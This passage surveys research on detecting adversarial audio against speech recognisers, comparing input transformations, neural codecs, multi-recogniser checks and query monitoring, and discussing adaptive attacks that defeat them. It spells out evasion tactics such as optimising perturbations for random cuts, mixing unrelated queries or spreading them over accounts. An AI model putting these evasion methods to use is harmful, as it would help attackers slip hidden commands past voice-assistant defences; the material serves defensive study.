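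All of these transformations except the shelf filter have a setting for how much they discard. Discarding too little leaves the perturbation in place, while discarding too much changes benign transcripts as well. Hussain and colleagues tried a range of settings against the Carlini and Wagner attack and found that the AUROC generally fell at both ends of the range. Mel inversion was the least sensitive to its setting and worked with a wide range of band numbers, possibly because its phase estimate distorts the audio at any setting.

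### What WaveGuard detected

Hussain and colleagues used the first 100 recordings in the Common Voice test set. They ran the Carlini and Wagner attack and Neekhara and colleagues' universal perturbation against DeepSpeech. They ran Qin and colleagues' masking attack and its louder version for simulated rooms against Lingvo. Each targeted attack used one of four target phrases, such as "browse to evil dot com". The table gives the AUROC, followed by the accuracy at the chosen threshold.

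| Transformation | Carlini and Wagner | Masking attack | Masking attack for rooms | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 1.00; 100% | 1.00; 100% | 1.00; 100% | 0.91; 88% |
| Quantisation | 0.99; 98.5% | 1.00; 99% | 0.93; 95% | 0.92; 88% |
| Shelf filtering | 1.00; 99.5% | 1.00; 100% | 1.00; 100% | 0.92; 86% |
| Mel inversion | 1.00; 100% | 1.00; 100% | 1.00; 100% | 0.97; 92% |
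| LPC | 1.00; 100% | 1.00; 100% | 1.00; 100% | 0.91; 83% |

These are the best results so far for targeted attacks on full sentences, and they require only simple operations and one extra transcription. But even with no false positives on 100 benign recordings, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 3%. The results also apply only to attackers who ignored the detector, since an attacker who knows which transformation is used can evade three of the five transformations with a fairly quiet perturbation.

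The transcripts from the test show why the masking attack is so easy to detect. In one example, the speaker says "this is no place for you" and Lingvo outputs "hey google". Four of the five transformations restore the original sentence exactly, and shelf filtering gets only the first two words wrong. The masking attack puts its noise where people can't hear it, but that doesn't protect the attack from these transformations.

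The version for simulated rooms is harder to disrupt, because the attacker designs it to survive echoes. In the published example, Lingvo outputs "hey google cancel my medical appointment". After quantisation it outputs "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment". The CER between the two transcripts is only about 0.14, below the threshold of 0.26 for quantisation on Lingvo. The other four transformations garble most of the command. The room version produced its exact target in only 47% of cases, which partly explains the detectors' high scores against it.

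Universal perturbations were harder to detect, whichever transformation the detector used. Hussain and colleagues explain that such a perturbation distorts the original text without replacing it with a very different phrase, so the two transcripts differ less. Detection may also be harder because the attacker computes the perturbation to work on almost any speech instead of tuning it to one exact waveform, which weakens the main argument for this kind of detector. In addition, 19% of these examples had changed no more than half of the transcript, so some of the misses probably did limited damage.

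Making an existing perturbation louder did not help it evade the detector. Hussain and colleagues scaled up Carlini and Wagner perturbations until the largest change to a sample was 8,000, about a quarter of the maximum possible value. Mel inversion and LPC still classified between 97% and 99% of the recordings correctly. Carlini and Wagner's own louder perturbations did survive noise and MP3 compression, but they had computed those perturbations to withstand such changes, which is easier when more volume is allowed.

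The transformations take little time compared with transcription. On an ordinary processor, DeepSpeech took 2.5 seconds to transcribe each recording, while quantisation took 0.001 seconds, mel inversion 0.6 and LPC 0.8. The second transcription can run alongside the first, so the user waits only slightly longer, but the company pays for twice the computing.

Kwon, Yoon and Park (2020), in *Acoustic-decoy*, obtained similar results by applying a low-pass filter, reducing the audio to 8 bits, and removing silent passages. On adversarial examples, these changes reduced the similarity rate to 6.21%, 1.27% and 0.66% respectively, and comparison with the original recording detected 97% of the attacks. Removing silence had the largest effect, even though it leaves the spoken parts unchanged. This may be because it deletes the part of the perturbation in the pauses and shifts the rest, so that the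 recogniser divides it into different frames.

The idea also works for recognising speakers. In *FraudWhistler*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) distort each recording in six ways and measure how much the speaker scores vary. They report 98.7% accuracy in detecting adversarial examples.

### Neural codecs

A neural audio codec is a compression program in which trained networks take the place of hand-designed rules. One network, the encoder, turns the sound into a series of vectors, and another, the decoder, turns them back into sound. In between, the codec replaces each vector with entries from fixed lists called codebooks. The first codebook supplies the entry closest to the vector r₁, the second supplies the entry closest to what is left over, and so on:

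q_k = Q_k(r_k), r_{k+1} = r_k − q_k.

Here Q_k picks the nearest entry in codebook k, and the decoder receives the sum of all the q_k. To use single numbers instead of vectors, suppose the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10 and the second contains −2, 0 and 2. The value 7.05 becomes 5 + 2 = 7. If an attacker changes it to 7.2, the result is still 7, so the change is lost. A third codebook containing −0.2, 0 and 0.2 would turn the two values into 7 and 7.2, preserving the change. The number of codebooks therefore controls how much detail the codec keeps, much like the number of bits in quantisation.

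*Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification* (2024) used such codecs as detectors and found that one called DAC detected attacks best while hardly distorting genuine speech. For speech recognition, *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tested DAC and two other codecs, EnCodec and Mimi, with small versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. The study measured how well each codec restored the correct text and did not build a detector, but its results show how far a codec changes the transcript of an attacked recording. The table gives the word error rate against the true text for 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings, with a weak untargeted PGD attack. The compressed versions are similar in size except for MP3, which can't compress as far and uses almost twice as much data.

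| Audio given to the recogniser | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Attacked | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| Attacked, then MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Attacked, then Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Attacked, then EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| Attacked, then DAC | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Attacked, then Mimi | 8.9% | 5.2% |

On Whisper, a neural codec removes most of the errors the attack caused, so the transcripts before and after the codec must often differ greatly, and a detector can use that difference. On wav2vec 2.0, the attack does little damage, so there is less difference to detect. MP3 and Opus at these sizes make wav2vec 2.0's transcripts worse than the attack did, so a detector that used them would probably raise many false alarms on benign speech.

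When the attacker did not know about the codec, the number of codebooks showed the same trade-off as WaveGuard's settings. Using very few codebooks damaged the speech, using very many let the attack through, and error rates were lowest in between. To test whether the best setting depended on the codec or on the attack, Prescott and colleagues repeated the experiment with two attacks that took the codec into account.

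Such an attacker struggles to get a useful gradient because the codec picks the nearest entry, and a tiny change to the sound usually leaves that choice the same. The gradient is then zero and doesn't show which way to change the sound. The first attack, a standard one, computes the gradient as if the codec returned its input unchanged. Whisper's error rate stayed near 7% with all three codecs. In the simpler attack, perturbations of the same size had raised it to 77% without a codec. A defender who tested only this first attack would have concluded that the codecs were highly secure.

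The second attack replaces each jump with a gradual blend of nearby entries while it computes the perturbation, then tests the result on the real codec. Error rates rose substantially with few or a moderate number of codebooks, and the middle settings lost most of their advantage. In many cases, adding codebooks now lowered the error rate or made no difference, though not for DAC with Whisper. Prescott and colleagues conclude that the best number of codebooks depends on the attack, and they don't claim that their second attack is the strongest possible.

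Their experiments cover only untargeted attacks. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports that EnCodec was the most effective of several changes to the audio against a targeted attack on an audio-language model. However, *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) describes perturbations that survive such compression. The finding about settings matters for WaveGuard too, because Hussain and colleagues compared compression strengths on Carlini and Wagner examples made without regard to the detector. Their values of 6 bits and 80 bands work well against that attack, but a defender who expects a different attack would have to repeat the search.

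## Detectors that compare segments, recognisers or successive queries

A transformation has to be strong enough to disrupt the attack but mild enough that ordinary speech is still transcribed correctly. A defender can avoid this trade-off by leaving the audio unchanged and comparing the transcript of half the recording with that of the whole, or comparing transcripts from different recognisers. A transcription service can also compare each new recording with the customer's earlier ones. Unusually similar recordings can suggest an attack, because an attacker who can't see inside the recogniser may have to submit hundreds of versions of the same clip.

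### Half a recording against the whole

The temporal dependency test described earlier compares the transcript of the first part of a recording with the matching part of the full transcript. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) usually cut the recording in half and shorten the full transcript to the length of the partial one.

In one example, the speaker says "then good bye said the rats and they went home". The first half alone gives "then good bye said the raps", so one word in six differs and the WER is 0.17. In another, the attacker makes DeepSpeech output "this is an adversarial example". The first half alone gives "thes on adequate", which has no word in common with "this is an", so the WER is 1.

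DeepSpeech processes a recording both forwards and backwards, so the perturbation in the second half helps to produce the target text in the first. Cutting the recording removes that help. This affects ordinary speech less, because the sound of "good bye" is usually enough to identify the words. The target text also doesn't have to line up with the speech, and a short command such as "hey google" may depend on noise spread over the whole clip.

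Yang and colleagues tried three distance measures: WER, CER and the longest common prefix, which is the number of characters two texts share before they first differ. The table gives the AUROC for Carlini and Wagner's attack with the cut at the halfway point. The last column is for a small recurrent network they trained to classify the recordings directly.

| Recordings | WER | CER | Common prefix | Trained network |
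|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| Common Voice | 0.936 | 0.916 | 0.859 | 0.712 |

The common prefix probably does worse because one wrong letter near the start gives a low score even if the rest matches. The trained network is a weak baseline. Samizade and colleagues' convolutional network classified 99.3% of recordings correctly on the same kind of attack, so the table does not show that temporal dependency beats audio classifiers in general. The position of the cut made little difference, though the best reported AUROC, 0.969, came from cutting at four-fifths and using the CER.

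When Yang and colleagues cut the audio at the halfway point, the method also detected every CommanderSong example they tested. However, they give no false positive rate for unaltered songs, and a speech recogniser may well produce inconsistent transcripts of half a song and the whole song even when the song is unaltered. A much simpler check, rounding the samples, also detected all 25 songs they tried it on.

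The method needs a recording long enough to cut. Yang and colleagues left out the one-second commands that Alzantot and colleagues attacked, because a single word has too little structure over time. The full sentences Yang and colleagues used lasted about four seconds on average. A command such as "turn on the light" has only two words in each half, so a single misheard word gives a WER of 0.5. Many voice assistant commands are about this short.

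Yang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector, using 50 recordings from each collection. Altering only the first half produced the target text in 2% of cases. When they attacked the two halves separately and joined them, the joined recording no longer gave the target. They then optimised the perturbation for the whole recording and its first half together, which lowered the AUROC to 0.607 with the WER and 0.518 with the CER. When the detector cut at two-thirds instead, the AUROC was 0.957.

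They recommend choosing the cut at random for each recording, between 20% and 80% of its length. With a random cut, the AUROC was 0.889 against an attack prepared for one cut and 0.785 against an attack prepared for three. They conclude that the method resists the adaptive attacks they considered. That claim is too strong even for their own results, since an attacker who knew the cut brought the detector close to chance, and other researchers later defeated the method. The method was still influential, and Abdullah and colleagues chose it as the detector on which to test Kenansville.

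### One recording, several recognisers

MVP-EARS takes its name from multi-version programming, a practice dating from 1977 in which several teams write the same program independently and a supervisor compares the outputs as the versions run side by side. Independent teams seldom make the same mistake, so a fault in one version shows up as a disagreement. Makers of airliner flight control software use this method. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2018) treats speech recognisers as independent versions of one program and an adversarial example as an input that exploits a fault in one of them.

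In one adversarial recording, the speaker says "I wish you wouldn't" but DeepSpeech 0.1.0 outputs "a sight for sore eyes". The next release, DeepSpeech 0.1.1, outputs "I wish you live", while Google's and Amazon's services both transcribe the sentence correctly. The outputs differ because the attacker fitted the perturbation to the parameters of DeepSpeech 0.1.0, and the other recognisers have different parameters.

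Zeng and colleagues tested this by trying to make attacks that transfer from one recogniser to another. They followed a procedure from the CommanderSong paper that first attacks Kaldi, then attacks DeepSpeech starting from the resulting recording. The final recordings fooled DeepSpeech but no longer fooled Kaldi. Changing a single setting in Kaldi also stopped ordinary CommanderSong examples from working.

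The detector compares the protected recogniser's transcript with that of each added recogniser. Two recognisers may spell the same sounds differently, so it first converts every word into a code for its pronunciation. It then computes the Jaro-Winkler similarity of the two coded texts a and b, which is usually defined as

J = ⅓ · (m/|a| + m/|b| + (m − t)/m), JW = J + 0.1 · ℓ · (1 − J).

Here |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two texts, m is the number of characters that match at roughly the same position, t is half the number of matching characters that appear in a different order, and ℓ is the length of the shared beginning, up to four characters. Identical texts score 1. For "light" and "lights", five characters match in the same order, so J is 0.94 and JW is 0.97. A classifier uses the scores, one for each added recogniser, to decide whether the audio is adversarial.

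The pronunciation code helps most when the similarity measure is crude. The code reduced false alarms on 480 benign recordings from 38 to 3 with Google and Amazon as the added recognisers and a measure that counts shared elements. With Jaro-Winkler, which already tolerates small differences in spelling, it reduced them from 2 to 0.

The tests used 2,400 benign LibriSpeech recordings and 2,400 adversarial examples against DeepSpeech 0.1.0. Of the adversarial examples, 1,800 came from Carlini and Wagner's attack and 600 from a black-box attack that can insert only two words.

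| Added recognisers | Accuracy | False positive rate | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | 99.56% | 0.38% | 0.50% |
| Google | 98.92% | 1.71% | 0.46% |
| Amazon | 99.71% | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| All three | 99.88% | 0.04% | 0.21% |

In these tests, adding a recogniser worked well even when it was closely related to the attacked one. Adding Kaldi, which differs much more, brought detection accuracy below 80% because it mistranscribed too much benign speech. The added recogniser's accuracy on benign speech mattered more than how much it differed from the attacked one.

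The detector also worked on an attack missing from its training data. With one added recogniser and a threshold set only from benign speech, it detected at least 99.83% of all the adversarial examples at a false positive rate below 5%. Most audio classifiers do much worse on unfamiliar attacks, though neither attack here was designed to transfer between recognisers. The choice of recordings may also have helped. Carlini and Wagner supplied 990 of the adversarial examples, made from volunteers' recordings in Common Voice, whereas all the benign recordings were audiobook readings. Recognisers' transcripts probably differ more for volunteers' recordings than for audiobooks, with or without an attack.

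To imitate untargeted attacks, Zeng and colleagues added noise to 118 ordinary recordings until it had about four times the power of the speech. Their detector flagged more than 90% of the recordings. They present this as a success, but it looks more like a warning about false alarms. The noise was not computed to deceive a recogniser, and people could still understand the words, so the recordings are benign speech in a very loud room.

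The detector is also likely to miss an attack whose target text resembles the spoken words, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. For example, changing only the name in "call Anna" or one digit in an account number leaves two very similar transcripts. Zeng and colleagues argue that the detector still restricts attackers, who can no longer hide whatever command they like in whatever recording they like.

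### How well attacks transfer now

A multi-recogniser check fails if one recording makes every recogniser output the same command. In 2018, Zeng and colleagues had no way to produce such recordings, so they simulated them as sets of similarity scores between transcripts. To simulate an attack that fools both the protected recogniser and Google's, they took the score for that pair from benign recordings, since the two transcripts would agree as they do on benign speech. They took the other two scores from real attacks.

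A detector trained only on real attacks caught 99.83% of simulated attacks that fooled one added recogniser, but only 30% to 65% of those that fooled two of the three. A detector trained instead on simulated attacks that fooled two of the three correctly classified 97.2% of such attacks and benign recordings, but its false positive rate was 3.5%. In the household with 20 commands a day, it would wrongly refuse about five commands a week, compared with one every four months for the original detector. Further training does not help against an attack that fools all the recognisers.

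Whether attacks transfer between recognisers depends partly on how the recognisers work. *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, 2022) identifies six factors that affect the transfer of targeted attacks, including the use of MFCCs, the use of recurrent networks and vocabulary size. DeepSpeech has a recurrent network, but wav2vec 2.0 has none and works directly from the waveform, so evidence of poor transfer gathered when DeepSpeech was in common use may not apply to it.

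Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, found that targeted attacks do transfer between wav2vec 2.0 and three other models that first learn from unlabelled speech, HuBERT, Data2Vec and WavLM. By varying the models' components, they traced the effect mainly to this kind of learning. Attack methods have improved too. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) presents an attack that never contacts its target recogniser. It reports a 100% success rate for this attack, compared with about 30% and 50% for two earlier attacks of the same type. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) reports better transfer across three modern recognisers when the attack manipulates basic acoustic features that all of them use.

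In recent experiments, some untargeted attacks transferred between recognisers better than others. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), perturbations made for wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT raised the other model's WER from 2% to as much as 19%, but had no useful effect on Whisper. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT both use CTC output and were trained similarly, while Whisper is an encoder-decoder model. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that transfers from Whisper to CTC models. It alters features of the speech and uses a neural network to generate new audio from them. Examples made with a small Whisper model also fooled larger Whisper models and CTC versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. People who transcribed the audio had a WER of only 5.5%. Most of the older attacks in the same comparison transferred poorly.

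Adversarial examples transfer best between a public model and private versions derived from it. Many organisations fine-tune a model such as Whisper, meaning they train it further on their own recordings. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) computed quiet untargeted perturbations on the public models and applied them to fine-tuned versions for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The average WER rose from 16.4% to 92.6% without any queries to the fine-tuned models. Even models fine-tuned on up to 1,000 hours of speech remained vulnerable.

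These untargeted results are less of a threat to a multi-recogniser check than the high WERs suggest, because two recognisers can both be wrong and still disagree. If an attack makes one output "dern an o lie" and the other "torn in a line", the detector can flag the recording. The targeted results of Olivier and colleagues are more serious because both recognisers output the attacker's command. A defender would do better to pair recognisers of different designs and training, such as Whisper with a CTC model, than two descendants of the same public model. Even that doesn't guarantee detection, because some of the examples of Chen and colleagues described earlier fooled Microsoft's service but not the next versions of DeepSpeech.

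### A run of near-identical recordings

An attacker whose recordings do not transfer may have to experiment on the real service. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed a way to detect such experiments in image classification. The detector stores each user's recent images and measures the average distance from a new image to its nearest neighbours among them. A very small distance suggests that the user is adjusting one image step by step, and the operator can then ban the account.

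Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Universal Defense for Query-Based Audio Adversarial Attacks*, adapted the idea to speech by using audio fingerprints, the technique that lets a phone identify a song playing in a bar. The program finds the strongest peaks in the spectrogram and stores their frequencies and times as a vector. A faint perturbation hardly moves these peaks, so successive versions of an attack have nearly the same fingerprint. The detector compares the new fingerprint x with the last 75, y₁ to y₇₅, and computes a weighted average of their similarities:

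s = Σ_i α_i · (x · y_i) / (‖x‖ ‖y_i‖).

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The weights α_i add up to 1 and are lower where the similarity fluctuates sharply, to limit the effect of unrelated recordings that an attacker mixes in. Guo and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of benign recordings if they arrived in random order. Real customers send recordings in a less random order. A person who repeats a command produces a new sound with new peaks, but an app that resends the same file after a failed upload could resemble an attacker.

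The table shows results for four attacks. An alarm can occur once in every 75 queries, and the last column gives the share of these opportunities that produced one.

| Attack | Queries per adversarial example | Alarms | Share of possible alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommanderSong | about 300 | 3.9 | 98% |
| Devil's Whisper | about 150 | 1.7 | 85% |
| Qin and colleagues (masking) | about 5,000 | 56 | 84% |
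| Carlini and Wagner | about 1,000 | 11 | 82.5% |

The last column, which Guo and colleagues call the detection success rate, does not measure the share of attackers caught. An attacker who would set off 56 alarms while making one recording loses the account at the first, so the method is stronger against long attacks than these percentages suggest. Adding a little noise to each recording before taking the fingerprint raised the average from 87% to 94%, probably because noise fills the pauses in speech and gives the program more peaks to compare.

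The choice of attacks is a bigger weakness. CommanderSong and the attacks by Carlini and Wagner and by Qin and colleagues are white-box, so the attacker can make every adjustment on a private computer, and the "queries" in the table are steps that a transcription service would never receive. Only Devil's Whisper, which combines a local substitute model with queries to commercial services, tests the detector in its intended setting. It also gives the detector the fewest chances to raise an alarm, about two per recording. Guo and colleagues list black-box attacks that need 30,000 to 150,000 queries and should be far easier to notice, but did not test the detector on them. Kenansville needs fewer than 15 queries.

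An attacker can also hide the attack queries by mixing in unrelated recordings. When half of the queries were unrelated, the share of possible alarms fell to 33% for Devil's Whisper but stayed above 75% for the other three attacks. When 60% were unrelated, it fell to between 0% and 5% for all four. Guo and colleagues argue that the extra queries would make an attack very expensive. However, a 60% share requires only three unrelated recordings for every two attack queries, which raises the total for Devil's Whisper from 150 queries to 375. Spreading the queries over several accounts might also hide the attack, unless the service can link the accounts.

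Query monitoring has to catch the attacker before the adversarial recording is finished. The test queries come from the attacker's account, but the finished recording may reach the service through the victim's home assistant, which picks it up only once, and nothing in the victim's history resembles it. Monitoring also cannot catch an attacker who prepared the recording on a public model. Guo and colleagues concede that attacks without the repeated adjustments are becoming more common.

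### What each check costs and assumes

| Check | Extra work | Assumption about the attack | Main way to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal dependency | A transcription of the first part | The target text changes when the recording is cut | Prepare the recording for the likely cuts |
| Several recognisers | A full transcription for each added recogniser | It does not produce the same text on all of them | Make a targeted attack that transfers, or change only a word or two |
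| Query monitoring | A comparison with 75 stored fingerprints | The attacker must send many similar recordings | Send no queries, or mix in unrelated ones |

Temporal dependency adds about 50% more computing when the cut is at the halfway point, and the company needs no other software. MVP-EARS with DeepSpeech 0.1.1 added only 0.065 seconds to an average transcription time of 8.8 seconds because the two recognisers ran at the same time, but the company still pays to run both. Using another company's service adds fees and delay, and sends customers' recordings to an outsider. Zeng and colleagues found Amazon's service slow to respond and suggest running several good recognisers locally instead. Query monitoring needs the least computing, but the company has to keep a record of what each customer sent.

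Using query monitoring and a second recogniser together makes sense against a black-box attacker who has to experiment, since fooling two recognisers takes more queries than fooling one. But a targeted attack that transfers without any queries escapes both checks. A temporal dependency check does not rely on attacks transferring poorly, so it could still flag such a recording unless the attacker had designed it to withstand being cut.

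## Whether detection holds against an attacker who knows the detector

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an attack on the version of the temporal dependency detector that is hardest to evade, which cuts each recording at a random point. Hussain and colleagues report that the attack fooled the detector every time and added very little noise, because the attacker had optimised each recording for several different cuts. The result contradicts Yang and colleagues' claim that their detector, unlike four simple input transformations they also tested, resists adaptive attacks. In *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency* (2020), Zhang and colleagues evaded the same detector with adversarial examples that stay consistent over time, as ordinary speech does.

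Some researchers argue that, despite such defeats, a detector is still worth having if attackers can only evade it with a louder perturbation, which people or other software may notice. Others argue that reliable detection is about as hard as reliable recognition, so a near-perfect score against attackers unaware of the detector proves little. Both can be partly right, because the dispute is about how much louder a detector forces the attacker to make the perturbation.

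### Ten broken detectors and a proof

The case against detectors comes from research on images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten published detectors of adversarial images. Some used a second network trained to recognise such images, while others compared statistics of the image or of the classifier's activations with their usual values. They changed the attacker's loss to account for each detector, and evaded all ten. They concluded that properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. Attackers might likewise be able to avoid high-frequency noise, uncertain token probabilities and fragile transcripts in audio.

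Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a theorem that makes such failures less surprising. It concerns detectors, defined here as classifiers that can either label an input or reject it as adversarial. A detector is robust at distance ε around an input x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered input within ε of x, either gives the same label or rejects. Given such a detector, one can build a classifier that never rejects and correctly labels every altered input within ε/2 of x.

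Suppose the new classifier receives an altered input x̂ that lies within ε/2 of the original x. It works in two steps:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, output that label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ until the detector accepts one, called x′, and output the label of x′.

The search always finds something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The label is also always right. By the triangle inequality,

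d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so x′ lies within the distance at which the detector either labels correctly or rejects. It did not reject x′, so the label must be correct. Engineers know the same relationship from error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

This classifier would take far too much computation to run. For a five-second recording of 80,000 samples, each of which may change by up to 50 steps in either direction, it would have to search 101 to the power of 80,000 candidates. The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility that detection is the easier problem in practice. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to turn extra computing into robustness, and that the evidence suggests the limit is a shortage of training data. The construction needs no more data than the detector did. If a detector's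 score implies a classifier far better than any known, then either the detector is an unrecognised breakthrough or a stronger attack will break it.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published image detectors, and the results of 12 implied a classifier much more robust than the best available. One detector, tested on a standard set of small photographs, had a robust accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9. The implied classifier would be right 75% of the time at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier managed 30%. Another paper reported good detection of altered handwritten digits at a distance larger than the average gap between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. At that distance, an attacker could replace a 3 with an 8. Most of the 14 papers included no test against an adaptive attack.

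The comparison gives a different result for defences with a mathematical guarantee. On the same photographs, a detector of this kind had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% against changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, and a classifier had 39% against changes of up to 4. The theorem also holds in reverse, so a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2 yields an equally impractical detector robust to changes of size ε. Detection therefore gains only a factor of two in distance over classification.

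### From labels to transcripts

The theorem is about classifiers with a fixed list of labels, but its proof doesn't depend on the length of that list. Transcripts can therefore replace labels, but the definition of "correct" has to change. On clean speech, the English transformer in the DistriBlock tests got only 3.1% of words wrong, but 20% of its sentences contained an error. If only a perfect transcript counted as correct, the system would fail on a fifth of recordings even without an attack. A defender could accept any transcript with a WER below a threshold such as 10%. The proof would still work because it only requires that every recording the detector accepts within ε has an acceptable transcript.

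Most audio detectors are designed only to stop an attacker from producing a chosen transcript, and may accept a recording whose transcript is wrong in some other way. Applying the construction to such a detector gives a recogniser that resists targeted attacks at half the distance but can still transcribe speech incorrectly. That would be a smaller achievement than a fully robust recogniser, so a high score against targeted attacks is less suspicious than the same score against all attacks.

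The proof also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. The largest change to any sample is such a measure, but loudness relative to the hearing threshold may not be, because each recording has its own thresholds. The theorem therefore does not directly cover masking attacks. Tramèr points out a similar problem with adversarial stickers on images, whose size is usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels changed.

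Halving the largest change to the audio makes the perturbation 6 decibels quieter. If a detector withstood every targeted attack at least 29 decibels quieter than the speech, there would therefore be a recogniser that withstands those at least 35 decibels quieter.

### How much louder the attacks on WaveGuard had to be

Hussain and colleagues give the most detailed figures on what a detector costs an adaptive attacker. Their attacker knows everything about WaveGuard and searches for one perturbation that makes DeepSpeech output the target both before and after the transformation g. The loss is

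c · ‖δ‖² + c₁ · l_t(f(x + δ), ŷ) + c₂ · l_t(f(g(x + δ)), ŷ),

where c, c₁ and c₂ set the weight of each part. The attacker also has a limit on the largest change to any sample. The researchers started with a limit of 500, on a scale that runs to 32,768, and raised it for the transformations that held out. The table gives the average size of the resulting perturbations, their peak relative to the peak of the speech, and the AUROC. The last column is the share of recordings that still gave the exact target after the transformation.

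| Transformation and limit | Largest change to a sample | Relative peak | AUROC | Target survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 500 | 81 | −45.3 dB | – | – |
| Shelf filtering, 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 0.45 | 72% |
| Quantisation, 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 0.11 | 81% |
| Resampling, 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 0.31 | 78% |
| Mel inversion, 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.97 | 0% |
| LPC, 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.94 | 0% |
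| Mel inversion, 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0.92 | 0% |
| LPC, 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0.77 | 0% |
| Mel inversion, 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 0.48 | 31% |
| LPC, 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 0.21 | 73% |

An attacker can evade detection based on shelf filtering with almost no increase in the loudness of the perturbation. Evading quantisation and resampling takes a larger increase, but the perturbations are still quieter than those in Carlini and Wagner's original attack, which averaged 31 decibels below the speech. An AUROC as low as 0.11 means that the adversarial recordings usually change less under the transformation than benign ones do, so the detector scores them as less suspicious than ordinary speech.

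Mel inversion and LPC are much harder to defeat. The attacker needs changes at least 25 times as large as on the undefended recogniser, with a peak about 15% to 18% as high as that of the speech. Hussain and colleagues attribute this to both methods rebuilding the sound from the features that matter to human hearing. They also think speech is harder than images to attack adaptively, because the attacker must get the right token at every time step after the transformation, rather than a single label. But the attack on temporal dependency also had to produce whole texts under several conditions, and it needed little extra noise.

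With LPC at a limit of 1,000, the AUROC fell to 0.77 even though none of the transformed recordings gave the exact target transcript. An attacker does not need an exact match, because WaveGuard tolerates some difference between the two transcripts and a slightly garbled command can pass. At very low false positive rates, mel inversion caught more of the adaptive attacks than LPC did, and Hussain and colleagues recommend mel inversion for products that people use directly.

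These figures show how much noise this particular attack needed, and a better one might need less. The researchers' first attempt was weaker because it used the same shortcut as the first attack on neural codecs described earlier, which ignores the transformation when computing the gradient. It beat quantisation and filtering but failed against mel inversion and LPC, which would have seemed unbreakable if the researchers had stopped there. They then wrote versions of both that allow more accurate gradients, and obtained the results in the table.

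Tramèr's theorem also gives a reason for caution. At the limit of 500, the detector with mel inversion classified 95.5% of recordings correctly. If it did as well against every targeted attack of that size, the theorem implies that some recogniser, possibly a very slow one, would be equally reliable against such attacks up to 250. That is about three times the average change that makes undefended DeepSpeech output the target every time. Such a recogniser may be possible, but it is more likely that someone could find a quieter attack on mel inversion.

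The test was in one respect harder on the detector than real use might be, because the researchers fixed the random noise that LPC uses, so the attacker knew it exactly. A company could generate new noise for each recording, and the attacker would then need a perturbation that works with most of the noise samples that might be generated.

### DistriBlock and the filter behind it

Pizarro and colleagues attacked DistriBlock by taking finished Carlini and Wagner examples and optimising them further, with an added penalty for unusual token probabilities. The attack worked on all seven recognisers. Average detection accuracy fell to between 45% and 61%, depending on the classifier; guessing gives 50%. The one clear exception was on the German recogniser, where an ensemble of nine voters stayed at 90%.

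The new recordings were much noisier. The researchers measured the noise by segmental SNR, which averages the SNR over short stretches of a recording and follows human perception better than the SNR of the whole recording. Across the seven recognisers, it fell from about 22 decibels to −1.5, so in a typical stretch the perturbation had slightly more energy than the speech.

Pizarro and colleagues then added a second check that removes frequencies above 7,000 hertz, suppresses steady noise in each frequency band, and compares the transcripts before and after, much as WaveGuard does. This check separated the adaptive examples from clean speech with an average accuracy of 88% to 97%, and from noisy speech with an average accuracy of 86% to 95%. Accuracy was lowest on the Mandarin transformer, at 71% to 89% on clean speech. The researchers conclude that an adaptive attack either fails against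 DistriBlock or is so noisy that filtering exposes it.

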